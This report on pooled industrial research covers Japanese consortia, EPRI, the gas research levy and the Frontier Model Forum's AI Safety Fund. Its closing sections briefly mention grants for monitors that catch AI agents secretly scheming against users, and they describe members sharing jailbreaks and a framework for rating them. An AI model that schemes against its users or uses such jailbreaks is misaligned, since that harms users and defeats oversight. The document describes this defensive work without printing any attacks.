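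Japanese companies had special reasons to join research consortia. The government cut back research grants to individual companies after it created a legal form for consortia in 1961, so firms that wanted a large subsidy had to work together. Researchers at big Japanese companies also seldom changed employers, so firms relied more on joint projects to exchange knowledge than American firms did, whose engineers might take ideas to a rival when they changed jobs. A consortium could therefore have added more to companies' knowledge in Japan than in the United States.

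### When joining raised companies' own spending

The effect of joining a consortium on Japanese companies' research spending depended on the mix of industries among its members. Sakakibara (1999), in *Knowledge Sharing in Cooperative Research and Development*, followed 155 companies for up to six years before and six years after they first joined a consortium, along with 112 similar companies that did not join. In the main estimate, joining a consortium whose members all came from one industry cut a company's total research spending by 34%, while joining one with the widest possible mix of industries raised it by 38%. The average consortium was quite mixed, and joining it raised spending by 10 to 13%.

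Sakakibara's explanation is that companies from different industries have more to teach one another and need to do their own research to learn it. Japanese companies often set up in-house groups to absorb a consortium's results, much as Cohen and Levinthal's theory predicts. Members from different industries are also less likely to compete for the same customers. Companies in the same industry are more likely to know the same things already, so they mainly use the consortium to share costs.

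This would reconcile the Japanese results with the cut that Irwin and Klenow found, since SEMATECH's members came from a narrow group of industries. Evidence from other American consortia also fits. In *How Do Consortia Organize Collaborative R&D?*, Majewski (2004) found that direct competitors were more likely to hire outsiders to do their joint research. She concluded that many consortia arrange their work to avoid spillovers, which also limits what members can learn from one another.

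The direction of Sakakibara's results is more believable than their size. The government subsidy averaged only about 54 million yen a year per company, and it is hard to see how one project of that size could change a company's entire research budget by a third. Companies that joined broad consortia may already have been expanding into new fields. An earlier study, *Japanese Research Consortia* (Branstetter and Sakakibara, 1997), also found that frequent participation raised research spending, but according to Sakakibara the increase was only about 2% for each additional consortium. Sakakibara suggests that the first consortium has the greatest effect, because companies get better at learning from others with practice.

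In the 1999 study, doubling the subsidy was associated with a 3.6% fall in a company's own research spending, so public money seems to have replaced a little private money. The town that matched its bakers' contributions made a study possible, but in Japan, on average, some of the money may have paid for work that companies would have funded anyway.

### Whether members also discovered more

Patents are a rough measure of companies' research output. Sakakibara's review reports that each additional consortium a company joined in a year raised its patents per research dollar by 4 to 8%. This is evidence that consortia can increase research output by more than their spending alone would.

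Branstetter and Sakakibara (2002), in *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?*, studied Japanese consortia formed between 1980 and 1992. Officials at the Japanese Patent Office matched each consortium's goals to classes of patents, which let the researchers count a company's patents in the relevant fields before, during and after the project and compare them with those of companies that did not join. These comparisons were important because the government tended to pick strong companies, which would have patented a lot anyway.

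Less strict comparisons of Japanese research consortia showed large benefits, but the gain shrank to about 5%, measured by US patents, in comparisons that allowed for lasting differences between companies and between projects. Japanese companies usually sought US patents only for their more promising ideas, so this gain is less likely to consist of trivial inventions.

The timing of the patents suggests that some members delayed patenting some of their ideas. Members' lead over non-members in patenting shrank around the time a typical consortium was ending, then grew again. Until 1990, the consortium owned many of the patents that came directly from joint research, so a company with a promising idea had reason to wait and patent it alone. Companies may also have needed several more years of their own research to develop what they had learned.

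Companies sometimes ran parallel in-house programs when they thought a consortium's technology would sell. Branstetter and Sakakibara could not measure these programs, so part of the 5% could have come from extra private research. If the consortium prompted that research, the consortium added to members' own work, but the patents from that work would make the pooled research look more productive than it was.

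Members did best when they already worked on similar technologies. They tended to do worse when they sold similar products, although this result was weaker and disappeared in some tests. Both findings fit the theory that joint research works best when members can easily use one another's findings but do not compete closely. The consortium's budget had little measurable effect. This may mean that the choice of members matters more than money, or only that the budget figures were poor.

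In Sakakibara's study, companies raised their research budgets more when the members' technologies differed more, but in the patent study, they produced more patents in the consortium's field when their technologies were more similar. The consortia whose members increased research spending the most were therefore not necessarily the most productive. Learning an unfamiliar field is expensive, and some of what a company learns there may lead to patents in other fields or to none.

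A similar study of American consortia that received money from the Commerce Department's Advanced Technology Program also found that participants became more productive, according to Sakakibara's review. But Japanese research managers were less enthusiastic. In 398 survey responses, they mentioned benefits such as better-trained researchers more often than new products, rated the typical project a modest success, and did not consider consortia critical to their competitive position.

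### Basic research

Branstetter and Sakakibara also found that consortia doing more basic research had better results. They asked managers how basic or applied a project's results were, how ambitious the project was, and how developed the industry was, then combined the answers into a score for each of 53 consortia. When a consortium's score was one standard deviation higher, the ratio of its members' patents after the project began to their patents before it was about a third higher.

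This is the best statistical evidence that basic research suits consortia, as Katz's theory predicts. But managers answered when projects had ended or nearly ended, and may have remembered successful ones as more ambitious. A young field might also produce a rush of patents with or without a consortium, though the results were similar when Branstetter and Sakakibara included companies that had not joined.

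But the score describes the research that companies did together. It does not show whether they closed their own basic research groups after joining, or whether they would have paid for the same work alone. A company could drop a $10 million basic research program, join a consortium that did $10 million of basic research, and still produce more patents.

The spending studies also do not isolate basic research. Irwin and Klenow, Flamm and Wang, and Sakakibara all used companies' total research and development budgets, which consist largely of product development. If a chip maker moved $20 million from long-term physics to the design of its next processor, its total would not change. Closing a duplicate testing line would lower the total without affecting basic research.

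For SEMATECH, the amounts involved were also too small to detect. The standard error on Irwin and Klenow's weighted estimate was about half a percentage point, or roughly $100 million a year for the six members they studied. SEMATECH's Centers of Excellence, which did its basic research, cost less than $9 million a year. Members could have raised or cut their own basic research spending by several times that amount without any visible change in the totals.

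## How pooled utility research fared when electricity and gas became competitive

The chip makers in SEMATECH were rivals from the start, but electricity and gas companies were protected monopolies when they set up their research institutes and lost some of that protection in the 1990s. The utilities' history therefore shows more directly how competition affects pooled research. In 1994, members of the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) contributed $424 million, about twice SEMATECH's annual budget. The Gas Research Institute depended on a compulsory charge instead of voluntary dues, so its history also shows how a levy fares under competition.

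### Why electric utilities began to pool research

American electric utilities traditionally left research to others. Equipment makers such as General Electric and Westinghouse developed new generators and paid for the work with revenue from a large volume of orders. In the 1960s the federal Atomic Energy Commission funded most longer-term energy research, nearly all of it on nuclear power.

Early attempts at joint research achieved little. According to EPRI Journal's *EPRI's 20th Anniversary* (1993), two engineers proposed an industry research organization in 1954, and Joseph Swidler, chairman of the Federal Power Commission, took up the idea in 1963. The utilities formed an Electric Research Council in 1965, but it had almost no staff, and raising money project by project brought in far less than the work needed.

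On November 9, 1965, a relay opened at Niagara Falls and overloaded other transmission lines. The failure spread until New York City and much of the Northeast lost power for about 12 hours. Congress learned in hearings that nobody had overall responsibility for the technical performance of the country's connected power systems.

In 1971 Senators Warren Magnuson and Ernest Hollings introduced a bill to create a federal agency for electricity research, funded by a small tax on every kilowatt-hour. Utility executives disliked the idea and asked for a year to develop an alternative. Shearon Harris, who headed the trade association of investor-owned utilities, spent much of that year visiting other chief executives to win them over. Harris recalled that they wanted to know how soon a million dollars would produce something their customers could see. A research manager at Consolidated Edison, the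 New York utility, described the hope of an industry laboratory like Bell Labs as the carrot and Magnuson's bill as the stick.

State regulators made it easier for utilities to fund joint research. Their national association supported a plan under which utilities would pay dues to a research institute and recover the money through customers' rates. EPRI was incorporated on these terms in 1972. The dues cost shareholders little, and a utility with a local monopoly did not have to worry that a neighbor would skip them and undercut its prices. By 1985, the institute had 473 voluntary members, which delivered about 70% of the nation's power, according to the EPRI Journal (1985).

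EPRI did not begin as a response to shrinking margins, nor did it replace basic research that utilities had given up, since few had done much. Its dues were legally voluntary, but they resembled a levy in that customers paid them, regulators approved them, and Congress had threatened a tax if the industry did nothing.

### A research charge on pipeline gas

The Gas Research Institute, founded in 1976, got its money from a mandatory levy on gas customers. Interstate pipeline companies collected the levy as a small charge in their rates and passed it to the institute. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) had to approve the institute's program and budget every year.

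GAO's *Electric Utility Restructuring* (1998) describes a weakness in the compulsory charge. A pipeline company that had to discount its rates to compete with another pipeline could also reduce its payments to the institute. Suppose two pipelines can serve the same factory, and each charges $1.00 to carry a unit of gas, including 2 cents for research. If one offers the factory a rate of 98 cents and takes the whole discount out of the research charge, it wins the business at no cost to itself and the institute loses its 2 cents.

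### Cuts that began before competition

The Energy Policy Act of 1992 encouraged competition in the wholesale power market. In 1996 FERC required utilities to carry other producers' electricity over their transmission lines. By early 1998 at least 17 states had adopted plans to restructure their electricity industries, but households and businesses were only beginning to choose their suppliers.

Utilities had started cutting research about five years earlier. One figure in the table comes from Fleishman's *Electric Utilities Making Major Cuts in R&D Spending*, which summarizes earlier GAO work. The others come directly from GAO, and all amounts are in 1995 dollars.

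| Source of funding | Period | Annual funding | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric utilities, total research | 1993–96 | $708 million to $476 million | −33% |
| Members' contributions to EPRI | 1994–96 | $424 million to $300 million | −29% |
| Eleven large state programs | 1993–96 | $83 million to $58 million | −30% |

These amounts overlap. Utilities' research spending included payments to EPRI, and some state programs shrank because utilities were giving them less.

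Research managers told GAO that their companies were cutting costs wherever they could to prepare for competition. Regulators had let utilities earn a fixed return on approved research projects. In a competitive market, the same projects would be an expense that raised the price of power, so managers now judged them by whether they would soon help lower rates. Of the 80 companies GAO contacted, 38 expected to cut their research further and only two expected to increase it.

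The cuts were large even though research had never been a major expense. It averaged about 0.3% of utilities' revenue in 1994, so a utility that abolished its entire research budget could have lowered a $100 bill by only about 30 cents. The state regulators' association had recommended spending 1%, but Fleishman reports that only six of 112 investor-owned utilities spent that much in 1993, and all six soon cut back substantially.

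GAO found that many utilities were also moving from collaborative and long-term research to proprietary projects with a quick payback. Work on advanced gas turbines, fuel cells and turning coal into gas lost support. According to Fleishman, shared research had become unattractive because a utility that paid for it might have to charge more than its competitors, and those competitors might benefit from the results without paying.

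Another reason was that some utilities expected to stop generating power and concentrate on delivering it. A company that owns only power lines has little use for a better turbine. Restructuring also took away some of the breadth of activities that, in Nelson's view, makes basic research worthwhile for a firm.

Utilities cut their support for shared research when budgets tightened. Between 1994 and 1996, 12 of the 80 companies GAO examined left EPRI, and most of the others stayed but paid less. An editorial in the EPRI Journal (1990) had argued that an increasingly competitive industry should share the cost of basic technology, as competing high-tech firms had begun to do.

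It made sense for each utility to reduce its payments to EPRI rather than leave. If a utility cut its contribution from $4 million to $3 million, EPRI's total income fell by only about 0.2%, so the utility lost almost nothing as long as it kept its access to the results. But when most members did this, the research available to every member, including those still paying in full, shrank by more than a quarter. The risk of losing access to the shared research keeps a member paying in full only if its only other choice is to leave.

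### Did EPRI's budget fall by 71%?

Some of the literature gives a much larger figure for EPRI's losses. Cohen and Sanyal (2005), in *Deregulation, Restructuring and Changing R&D Paradigms in the US Electric Utility Industry*, wrote that EPRI's budget had dropped by 71%. One of their sources was GAO's *Federal Research* (1996), on which GAO based its 1998 testimony.

According to the testimony, members' contributions to EPRI fell from $424 million to $300 million over two years, a drop of 29%. Cohen and Sanyal probably mistook a fall to 71% of the original amount for a fall of 71%. The 29% drop is in members' contributions, not EPRI's whole budget.

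*Energy R&D in Private and State-owned Utilities* (Sterlacchini, 2010) gives a similar number, a 72% fall between 1990 and 2004, but for all private energy research in the United States.

### What happened to in-house and shared research

Industry totals cannot show whether competition caused the cuts, because the same economic and political changes affected all utilities. Cohen and Sanyal therefore compared utilities in states that moved toward competition at different speeds, using the financial reports that 199 major investor-owned utilities filed with FERC from 1989 to 1997. They first estimated which utilities did any research, and then how much those that did spent on it.

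In the simplest comparison, research spending after 1992 fell by about 18% more at utilities in states that had at least begun to investigate deregulation by 1996 than at utilities in other states. The result was only weakly significant.

Cohen and Sanyal then separated the effect of expecting deregulation from the effect of deregulation itself. They scored each state from 0, for no activity, to 3, for a law that let customers choose suppliers, and used features such as its electricity prices to estimate how likely deregulation was. A utility that was certain to face deregulation spent about $2.6 million less a year on research than one that had no chance of it, which was about half the average of $5.3 million. But for a given likelihood, each step up the scale raised the average utility's spending by about $1.7 million. Cohen and Sanyal concluded that uncertainty caused much of the fall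 in research spending, and that research might recover once the new market settled.

*Powering Progress* (Sanyal and Cohen 2009), their later work, did not support this. It extended the data to 2000 and found that competition reduced research, as did the expectation of competition. Spending recovered temporarily when it became clear how the new market would work, then dropped again when states passed restructuring laws. Overall, it fell by 78.6% after restructuring.

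Some of that fall may be research that continued but was no longer reported. Cohen and Sanyal had stopped their earlier data at 1997 because large spenders such as Southern California Edison were selling power plants and shifting research to affiliated companies that did not have to report to FERC. Unreported research is unlikely to account for most of the decline, since GAO had found utilities cutting research well before 1997.

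Another of their papers, from 2004, bears most directly on pooling because it treats in-house and external research separately. External research included collaborative projects such as EPRI's and work that utilities paid outside contractors to do. Jamasb and Pollitt (2005), in *Deregulation and R&D in Network Industries*, a review of the evidence on electricity reform, report its main results:

| | In-house research | External research |
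|---|---|---|
| Average annual spending per utility | $1.84 million | $3.05 million |
| Effect of one step towards deregulation | −$1.08 million | +$1.55 million |
| Effect of stronger competition | Slight rise | Fall |

On these estimates, external research more than made up for the loss of in-house research while deregulation was approaching. This is the best evidence that pooling research can soften the effect of in-house cuts. A utility that did not know whether it would still own power plants in five years could close a laboratory and keep some access to new technology through EPRI or a contractor. But external research stopped making up for the loss when competition arrived and utilities had more reason to keep findings to themselves.

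Even the temporary rise is hard to reconcile with EPRI's accounts, which show contributions falling by 29% before retail competition had begun almost anywhere. The extra money may have gone to contractors. Alternatively, utilities everywhere may have been cutting their dues, with smaller cuts in states that were moving quickly toward competition. A comparison between states can miss a decline common to all of them. The separate measures of competition also gave conflicting results. For example, external spending was higher where more customers had the right to switch suppliers, but lower where more had actually switched.

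The 2004 paper also found that utilities with more in-house research spent more on external research, while external research had no clear effect on in-house work. Jamasb and Pollitt read this as a sign of absorptive capacity, the in-house expertise a firm needs to make use of outside research. That makes pooled research a fragile substitute, because a utility that closes its own laboratory may later see less reason to pay for the consortium.

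Research that mainly benefited the public was also vulnerable. Sanyal (2004), in *Powering a Green Progress*, estimated that utilities cut environmental research by 1.1% for each 1% increase in overall market competition.

### The end of the gas surcharge

Competition also ended the gas industry's research levy, though the levy lasted longer than many voluntary dues would have. In 1998 FERC approved a settlement that phased out the levy by 2004. In 2000, as its guaranteed income ran out, the Gas Research Institute merged with the older Institute of Gas Technology to form the Gas Technology Institute.

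The new institute had to find customers for its research. Local gas distributors have since paid for some joint projects through voluntary programs, often with permission from state regulators to recover the cost from their customers. These distributors are still monopolies in their areas, much like the electric utilities that founded EPRI.

The surcharge had supported gas research for more than two decades, compared with eight years of federal funding for SEMATECH. The surcharge protected the institute from individual companies that wanted to stop paying, but not from a change in policy. Competition made companies want to avoid the charge and made regulators less willing to impose it. Some electricity managers and officials still wanted a similar charge for EPRI, without the exemption for discounts, because it would have made EPRI's non-members pay too.

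### How EPRI kept its members

EPRI survived by letting utilities buy research programs separately. During the 1990s, it moved away from a single membership that covered its whole program, so a company that had sold its power plants could pay for research on transmission lines without also paying for research on boilers.

This dealt with one kind of free riding, because a utility that stopped paying for a program lost its privileged access to the results. It also made EPRI more responsive to its members. But as at MCC, long-term work was hard to sell when members chose what to buy. EPRI has therefore kept a separate program for earlier-stage research, though it is small compared with the work members choose.

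By the late 2010s, EPRI's members supplied about 90% of the electricity in the United States, and it had participants in dozens of other countries. Adjusted for inflation, its annual revenue of roughly $400 million was less than its members alone had contributed in 1996, when contributions had already fallen by 29%.

Many of EPRI's American members never faced full competition. California's electricity crisis of 2000 and 2001 cooled the early enthusiasm for restructuring, according to *Fifteen Years Later* in Technology's Stories, and many states kept their old systems. The National Academies' *The Persistent Underinvestment in Electric Power Innovation* reports that traditional integrated utilities and publicly owned ones still account for most electricity sales. It adds that when such utilities invested in innovation, they often did so jointly through EPRI, and regulators usually let them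 recover the cost. EPRI's survival is therefore weak evidence that voluntary pooling can last in a competitive industry.

### Less spending, more patents

Lower spending would matter less if utilities had mainly cut waste. Under the old rules, Cohen and Sanyal wrote, research was "essentially costless and riskless" to a utility, as long as regulators approved it. A company that can pass all its costs on to customers has little reason to stop a failing project. In Issues in Science and Technology, *Unleashing Innovation in Electricity Generation* supported reform, arguing that monopolies had no incentive to adopt efficient generators that already existed, and that removing barriers to competition would do more for innovation than spending more on research.

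Jamasb and Pollitt found some support for this view, concluding that companies seemed to get more innovation from each dollar of research after reform. In one study they reviewed, large electricity and petroleum companies obtained slightly more patents while spending less on research, and their equipment suppliers obtained considerably more. A study of firms that European governments had privatized, including the Italian electricity company ENEL, found that patents per researcher generally rose.

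ENEL also shows how a company can produce more patents while doing less long-term research. After its partial privatization, research spending fell only from 2.2% to 1.8% of sales, but the share of long-term projects fell from 60% to 20%. The share of research projects funded by ENEL's operating divisions rose from 40% to 80%. These divisions were likely to choose projects that would help them soon, which are more likely to lead to patents.

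The telephone industry had a similar experience. Jamasb and Pollitt describe a study of 17 former telephone monopolies in Europe that measured basic research by scientific publications and applied research by patents. As competition approached and arrived, the companies published less and patented more.

Patents are also a poor guide to productivity when companies' reasons for patenting change. Cohen and Sanyal note that American electric utilities did not patent their inventions, and that EPRI did not patent its own before 1990. A monopoly that shares its findings with other monopolies gains little from a patent, but a competitive company may need one to keep rivals from copying its invention. Some of the increase in patents after reform may reflect a new interest in owning inventions.

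Jamasb and Pollitt warned that a lasting decline in research could slow the development of radically new technology, and they did not claim that higher productivity made up for the loss of basic research. They recommended more basic research, more collaboration, and partnerships between companies and government. As they feared, American energy companies cut basic research by two thirds in one year while increasing spending on development, according to Issues in Science and Technology. The efficiency gains were probably real, but in a different kind of research from the basic research that was cut.

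### Whether pooling cushioned the loss

EPRI's income fell at least as fast as the research budgets of the utilities that supported it. Contributions shrank by about 16% a year from 1994 to 1996, while utilities' total research spending fell by about 12% a year from 1993 to 1996. The periods differ, so the gap between the two rates means little, but pooled research clearly did not hold steady while companies cut their own. GAO also found that utilities were turning away from collaborative projects.

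EPRI's members could still draw on $300 million of shared research in 1996, far more than any of them could have paid for alone, and the institute outlived many company laboratories. But these benefits had existed before competition arrived. To offset the new cuts in their own research, members would have had to increase their contributions to EPRI, or at least maintain them.

The timing of the cuts also suggests that lost protection mattered more than lost profits. Utilities began cutting costs when they expected competition, years before most of them faced it. Sterlacchini's figures show the same pattern in the United States and abroad. American private energy research fell fastest between 1990 and 1995, around the time of the 1992 act. Japanese electricity companies increased their research until Japan began its reforms in 1995, then reduced it. The European Union adopted its first electricity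 market law in 1996, and the industry's steepest cuts there came after 2000, as competition spread.

Electricity also became more of a commodity, since competing suppliers now sold a physically identical product. Sterlacchini argues that this left companies with little reason to do even short-term research, because they could raise profits more quickly by cutting the research budget.

State ownership seems to have protected research better than pooling did. Sterlacchini followed ten large electricity companies from 2000 to 2007, and all of them cut their research except Électricité de France, Vattenfall of Sweden and Hydro-Québec of Canada. Those three were government-owned and had the best operating margins. With only ten companies, the effect of ownership is hard to separate from that of other advantages. Électricité de France and Hydro-Québec still dominated their home markets, so they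 could afford research that a company under more pressure might have dropped.

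## What the Frontier Model Forum and its AI Safety Fund spend and produce

AI developers have pooled far less money than chip makers or electric utilities did. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' joint body, had operating revenue of $3 million in fiscal 2025, about 1% of what EPRI's members contributed in 1996. Its AI Safety Fund, which makes grants to outside researchers, has raised about $12 million since 2023. The Forum runs on membership fees, while the Fund's money comes from four of the member companies and several philanthropic donors.

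### Members, directors and dues

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, according to the Forum's *Publications* page. Its executive director named the same six members in testimony to a congressional subcommittee in June 2026 (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). DeepSeek and the other Chinese developers are not members.

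To join the Frontier Model Forum, a company must show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale, has a record of safety work, and intends to contribute. The Forum counts a model as "frontier" if it outperforms every other model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. This is looser than the usual meaning, which is the most capable general-purpose AI models of the moment. A company can therefore trail the leaders by some months and still be eligible.

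Each voting member of the Frontier Model Forum appoints one director to its board. Of the six directors listed in the Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025*, four hold policy or public-affairs jobs at their companies, and none has a research title. The founders promised an advisory board to help guide the Forum's strategy, but the Forum's current description of its governance mentions only the executive director and the members' board.

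The annual report gives operating revenue of $2 million for fiscal 2024 and $3 million for fiscal 2025. Both totals would fit a fee of $500,000 per company, paid by the four founders in the first year and all six members in the second. Tax data collected by the nonprofit database Siviq show that none of the early dues went to research grants in the year to June 2024. The Forum spent about $1 million that year, including $402,000 on staff, $202,000 on lawyers and $165,000 on advertising. Programs rose from 55% of its spending in fiscal 2024 to 61% in fiscal 2025. Even if the Forum had spent all its fiscal 2025 revenue, its programs would have received only about $1.8 million.

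The Forum's mandates are to identify best practices and support standards, to advance the science of AI safety and security, and to help companies, governments and others share information. It focuses on severe risks to public safety, such as AI systems that help people make biological weapons or carry out major cyberattacks.

The Forum's own staff mostly produce guidance. By August 2026 the Forum had published 18 short issue briefs and five longer technical reports. One brief discusses how capable a model must be in biology before its developer should test it further or add safeguards. Others cover how companies can protect their models from theft and whether reading a model's written reasoning can reveal bad behavior. This work resembles SEMATECH's standard-setting more than a laboratory's research.

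### The AI Safety Fund's two rounds

The founders announced the Fund in October 2023. In its launch text, the Frontier Model Forum (2024) argued that rapid advances in AI called for new academic research into safety, which the Fund would help support. The first donations totaled more than $10 million and came from the four founding companies, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the investor Jaan Tallinn. In describing the Fund, the Forum gives only the total, so the companies' share is unclear. Amazon and Meta are not among the listed donors.

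SRC is the closest in form of the earlier consortia. But the AI Safety Fund has raised less than half as much in total as SRC had in one year in the late 1980s, before adjusting for inflation. SRC also collected regular contributions, whereas the Fund's money will run out unless donors give again.

The first round of grants, in 2024, gave $4 million to 12 recipients, an average of about $333,000. The Fund invited researchers to apply instead of holding an open competition. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, the Fund would support only research on deployed versions of state-of-the-art models. This rule keeps the results relevant to products people use but excludes some basic research, such as training small models from scratch to learn how deception arises.

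The second round was an open call, and over 100 teams applied. The AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024), a call for biosecurity proposals, limited each project to one year and $600,000. Applicants had to submit a timeline with clear milestones, and reviewers would consider whether the results could be put to practical use. The fund set the same terms in a parallel call for cybersecurity research. SRC, by contrast, could support a student through a four-year doctorate.

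Proposals for both calls were due on January 20, 2025, but the Forum did not award the grants until that November. It gave more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients, an average of about $473,000. Applicants waited ten months for funding for projects that could last at most twelve months, a long delay in a field where developers release new models every few months.

### From an independent manager to the Forum

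Part of the delay may have come from a change of manager. The Meridian Institute, a nonprofit consultancy that also worked on climate, food and public health, had run the Fund since the start. In May 2025 it announced that it was closing because of a financial crisis, which it blamed on fewer projects and poor funding conditions for American nonprofits (Meridian Institute, 2025). The AI companies had not withdrawn their support, so the closure does not show how long they would keep paying for shared research.

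The Forum then took over the Fund from Meridian, the outside body that had administered the companies' money. The Forum answers to a board that the companies appoint, so a researcher who wants a grant from the Fund to show that an OpenAI model gives dangerous advice would have to apply to an organization that OpenAI helps to govern.

In its 2024 calls for proposals, the Fund said it was independent of its funders and promised that critical views of them would not disqualify a proposal. It also had a conflict-of-interest policy. The Forum's current description of the Fund omits the promise, though this does not show that the Forum has abandoned it.

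The new arrangement may also have advantages. According to a copy of the AI Safety Fund's transition notice, the Forum's "close connection" to leading developers is a benefit because the Forum can match grants to emerging safety priorities. Companies know which tests they lack and are more likely to use results they have asked for. However, SEMATECH's members had similar influence and mostly chose short-term work.

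The second-round grants went to recipients including several organizations that look for dangerous behavior in the member companies' models, and nothing in the list suggests that the Forum protected its members from awkward findings. However, the researchers had applied while Meridian was in charge and under its rules, so grants that the Forum plans and awards by itself will be a better test of its independence.

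The AI Safety Fund may not make many more grants. Its two grant rounds total about $9.2 million, which would leave $2.8 million of the $12 million before administrative costs. The Forum says it has allocated more than $10 million, which may include grants outside the two rounds. If so, less than $2 million remains. The Forum plans to spend the rest on "narrowly-scoped research projects that target urgent bottlenecks" in safety and security.

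No third round seems to have followed. An older version of the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page invited researchers to register interest in future rounds. By August 2026 the Forum had removed the invitation, and the page listed two rounds and the original donors. In June 2026 Meserole gave Congress the same figure the Forum had used the previous year, more than $10 million.

Companies have also funded safety research outside the AI Safety Fund. OpenAI gave £5.6 million to a £27 million program for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) leads the program, and Microsoft also supports it. OpenAI's contribution equals more than half of the AI Safety Fund.

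### What kind of research the grants support

Most of the second-round projects test what AI systems can do or how people might misuse them. The table sorts the 11 projects based on their titles in the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Some would fit in more than one row.

| Kind of project | Recipients and subjects |
|---|---|
| Evaluations of what AI systems can do | FutureHouse: benchmarks for AI-designed experiments; SecureBio: whether AI agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm; University of Illinois: cybersecurity risks of agents that operate computers |
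| Tests of misuse and safeguards | Faculty AI: automated attempts to get dangerous biological help from models; FAR.AI: the gap between models' safeguards and their attackers; Morgan State University: cybersecurity work with and without AI tools; Nemesys Insights: a benchmark and a study of how much AI helps people |
| Monitoring and detection | Apollo Research: monitors for scheming by AI agents; California Institute of Technology: detecting proteins that mimic known biological threats; Institute for Decentralized AI: oversight of networks of agents |
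| More basic questions | University of Toronto: how punishment among AI agents affects the way a group of them behaves |

Seven of the 11 projects are evaluations or misuse tests. These can be scientifically demanding, but each is meant for a specific use, usually to help a developer or a government decide whether a model is safe enough to release. Apollo Research's project is also practical. It aims to build software that can catch an AI agent secretly working against its users, without access to the agent's internal workings.

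The University of Toronto's project comes closest to basic research, because its findings might matter for many future systems but no company needs them for its next product. Human groups keep order partly by punishing people who break the rules, and the researchers are studying whether something similar emerges among AI agents.

The first round had a similar emphasis. The annual report describes that round's subjects as evaluations of biological risk, methods for dealing with dangerous capabilities, and ways to identify deceptive behavior by AI systems. Two recipients, SecureBio and Nemesys Insights, also won grants in the second round. Nemesys used its first grant to write about 1,000 prompts that test whether a model would help someone at each stage of making a bacterial weapon.

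This pattern dates from the Forum's founding announcement, which gave technical evaluations and benchmarks as examples of how the Forum would benefit the field (Frontier Model Forum, 2023). The Fund had never promised much basic research, so it did not drift from basic to applied work as MCC did.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Fund's best-known product is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which SecureBio developed to measure whether AI models can help with practical laboratory work on viruses. Such help is useful to vaccine researchers but could also help someone trying to make a weapon. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF*, the test has 322 questions about problems that arise in experiments and includes original photographs and microscope images. Experts checked the questions. SecureBio gives the test to companies' safety teams, regulators and academic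 researchers instead of publishing it.

The questions have several correct answers, and the person or model taking the test must choose all of them. If the correct statements are A, C and D, choosing only A and C is wrong. Researchers can also give partial credit by counting how many statements they would have to add or remove to reach the correct set, which in this case is one.

Researchers have since used the VCT to study people as well as models. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) combined it with other biology tests to compare novices who could use AI models with novices who had only ordinary internet access. Overall, AI access raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The exception was a separate virology test with long written answers, on which novices with AI scored 0.53 and those without it 0.58, a difference too small to mean much.

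*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomized trial in a physical laboratory and concludes that strong results on tests of knowledge may exaggerate how much AI helps with laboratory work. Novices with AI did need less time and fewer attempts to succeed at one task, growing cells. Experts write the questions on tests such as the VCT in technical language, but a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle equipment without contaminating it.

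The Forum has also paid for research of this kind. In June 2025 it announced that it was funding a large laboratory study with Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that works to prevent pandemics. Novices would attempt a multi-step procedure, some with a leading AI model and others with only the internet. Independent experts in biosafety and national security would review the results before publication.

The VCT shows how pooled funding can help competing companies. All of them need to know whether their models give dangerous help with viruses, but few have enough virologists to write hundreds of reliable questions. A shared test saves them from duplicating this work, lets outsiders compare their models, and reveals no trade secrets.

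### Sharing threats and rating jailbreaks

Some of the Forum's cooperation costs little and involves no research grants. In March 2025 all six members signed an agreement to share information about threats from attackers, new capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, and flaws in their models, such as jailbreaks, which are repeatable techniques for bypassing a model's safeguards.

A jailbreak that works on one company's model may also work on a rival's, so a warning can help both. But the Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement came 20 months after the Forum's founding. According to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, experts and lawyers spent the previous year settling what companies could share and what legal protection they needed. Meserole later asked Congress for clearer guidance on what antitrust law allows companies to share.

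By February 2026 the companies had shared collections of jailbreaks, details of security flaws and improved safety procedures, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop test data and guidance for prompts that could serve harmless or dangerous purposes. It says the exchange supported members' efforts to make their models safer, but gives no figures or examples that would let outsiders judge how much it helped. Some secrecy is unavoidable, since a published list of working jailbreaks would help attackers.

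Sharing remains voluntary and was at first limited to members. The Forum plans to try sharing with other frontier model developers. That would make the warnings more useful, but it would also give companies one less reason to join and pay dues.

In November 2026 the Forum released a framework for rating jailbreaks that make cyberattacks easier. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) compares it to CVSS, a system security teams use to score software flaws. Assessors score how much capability a jailbreak unlocks, how wide a range of tasks it works for, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. They then combine the four scores into a rating (Frontier Model Forum, *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*).

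Suppose one jailbreak gets a model to describe a well-known attack, but only after an expert has spent hours adjusting the prompt. Another is a short text that anyone can paste in to make the model help break into many kinds of systems. A company without a common scale might spend a week fixing the first jailbreak because someone happened to report it earlier. On the new scale, the second should rate much higher.

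The Forum still has to find out whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings, and whether the ratings match real differences in risk. It has invited outside comments until December 21, 2026. Executives from five of the six members endorsed the framework in the announcement. The sixth member, Meta, was not quoted, but that does not mean it disagreed.

### Objections and the Forum's stated purpose

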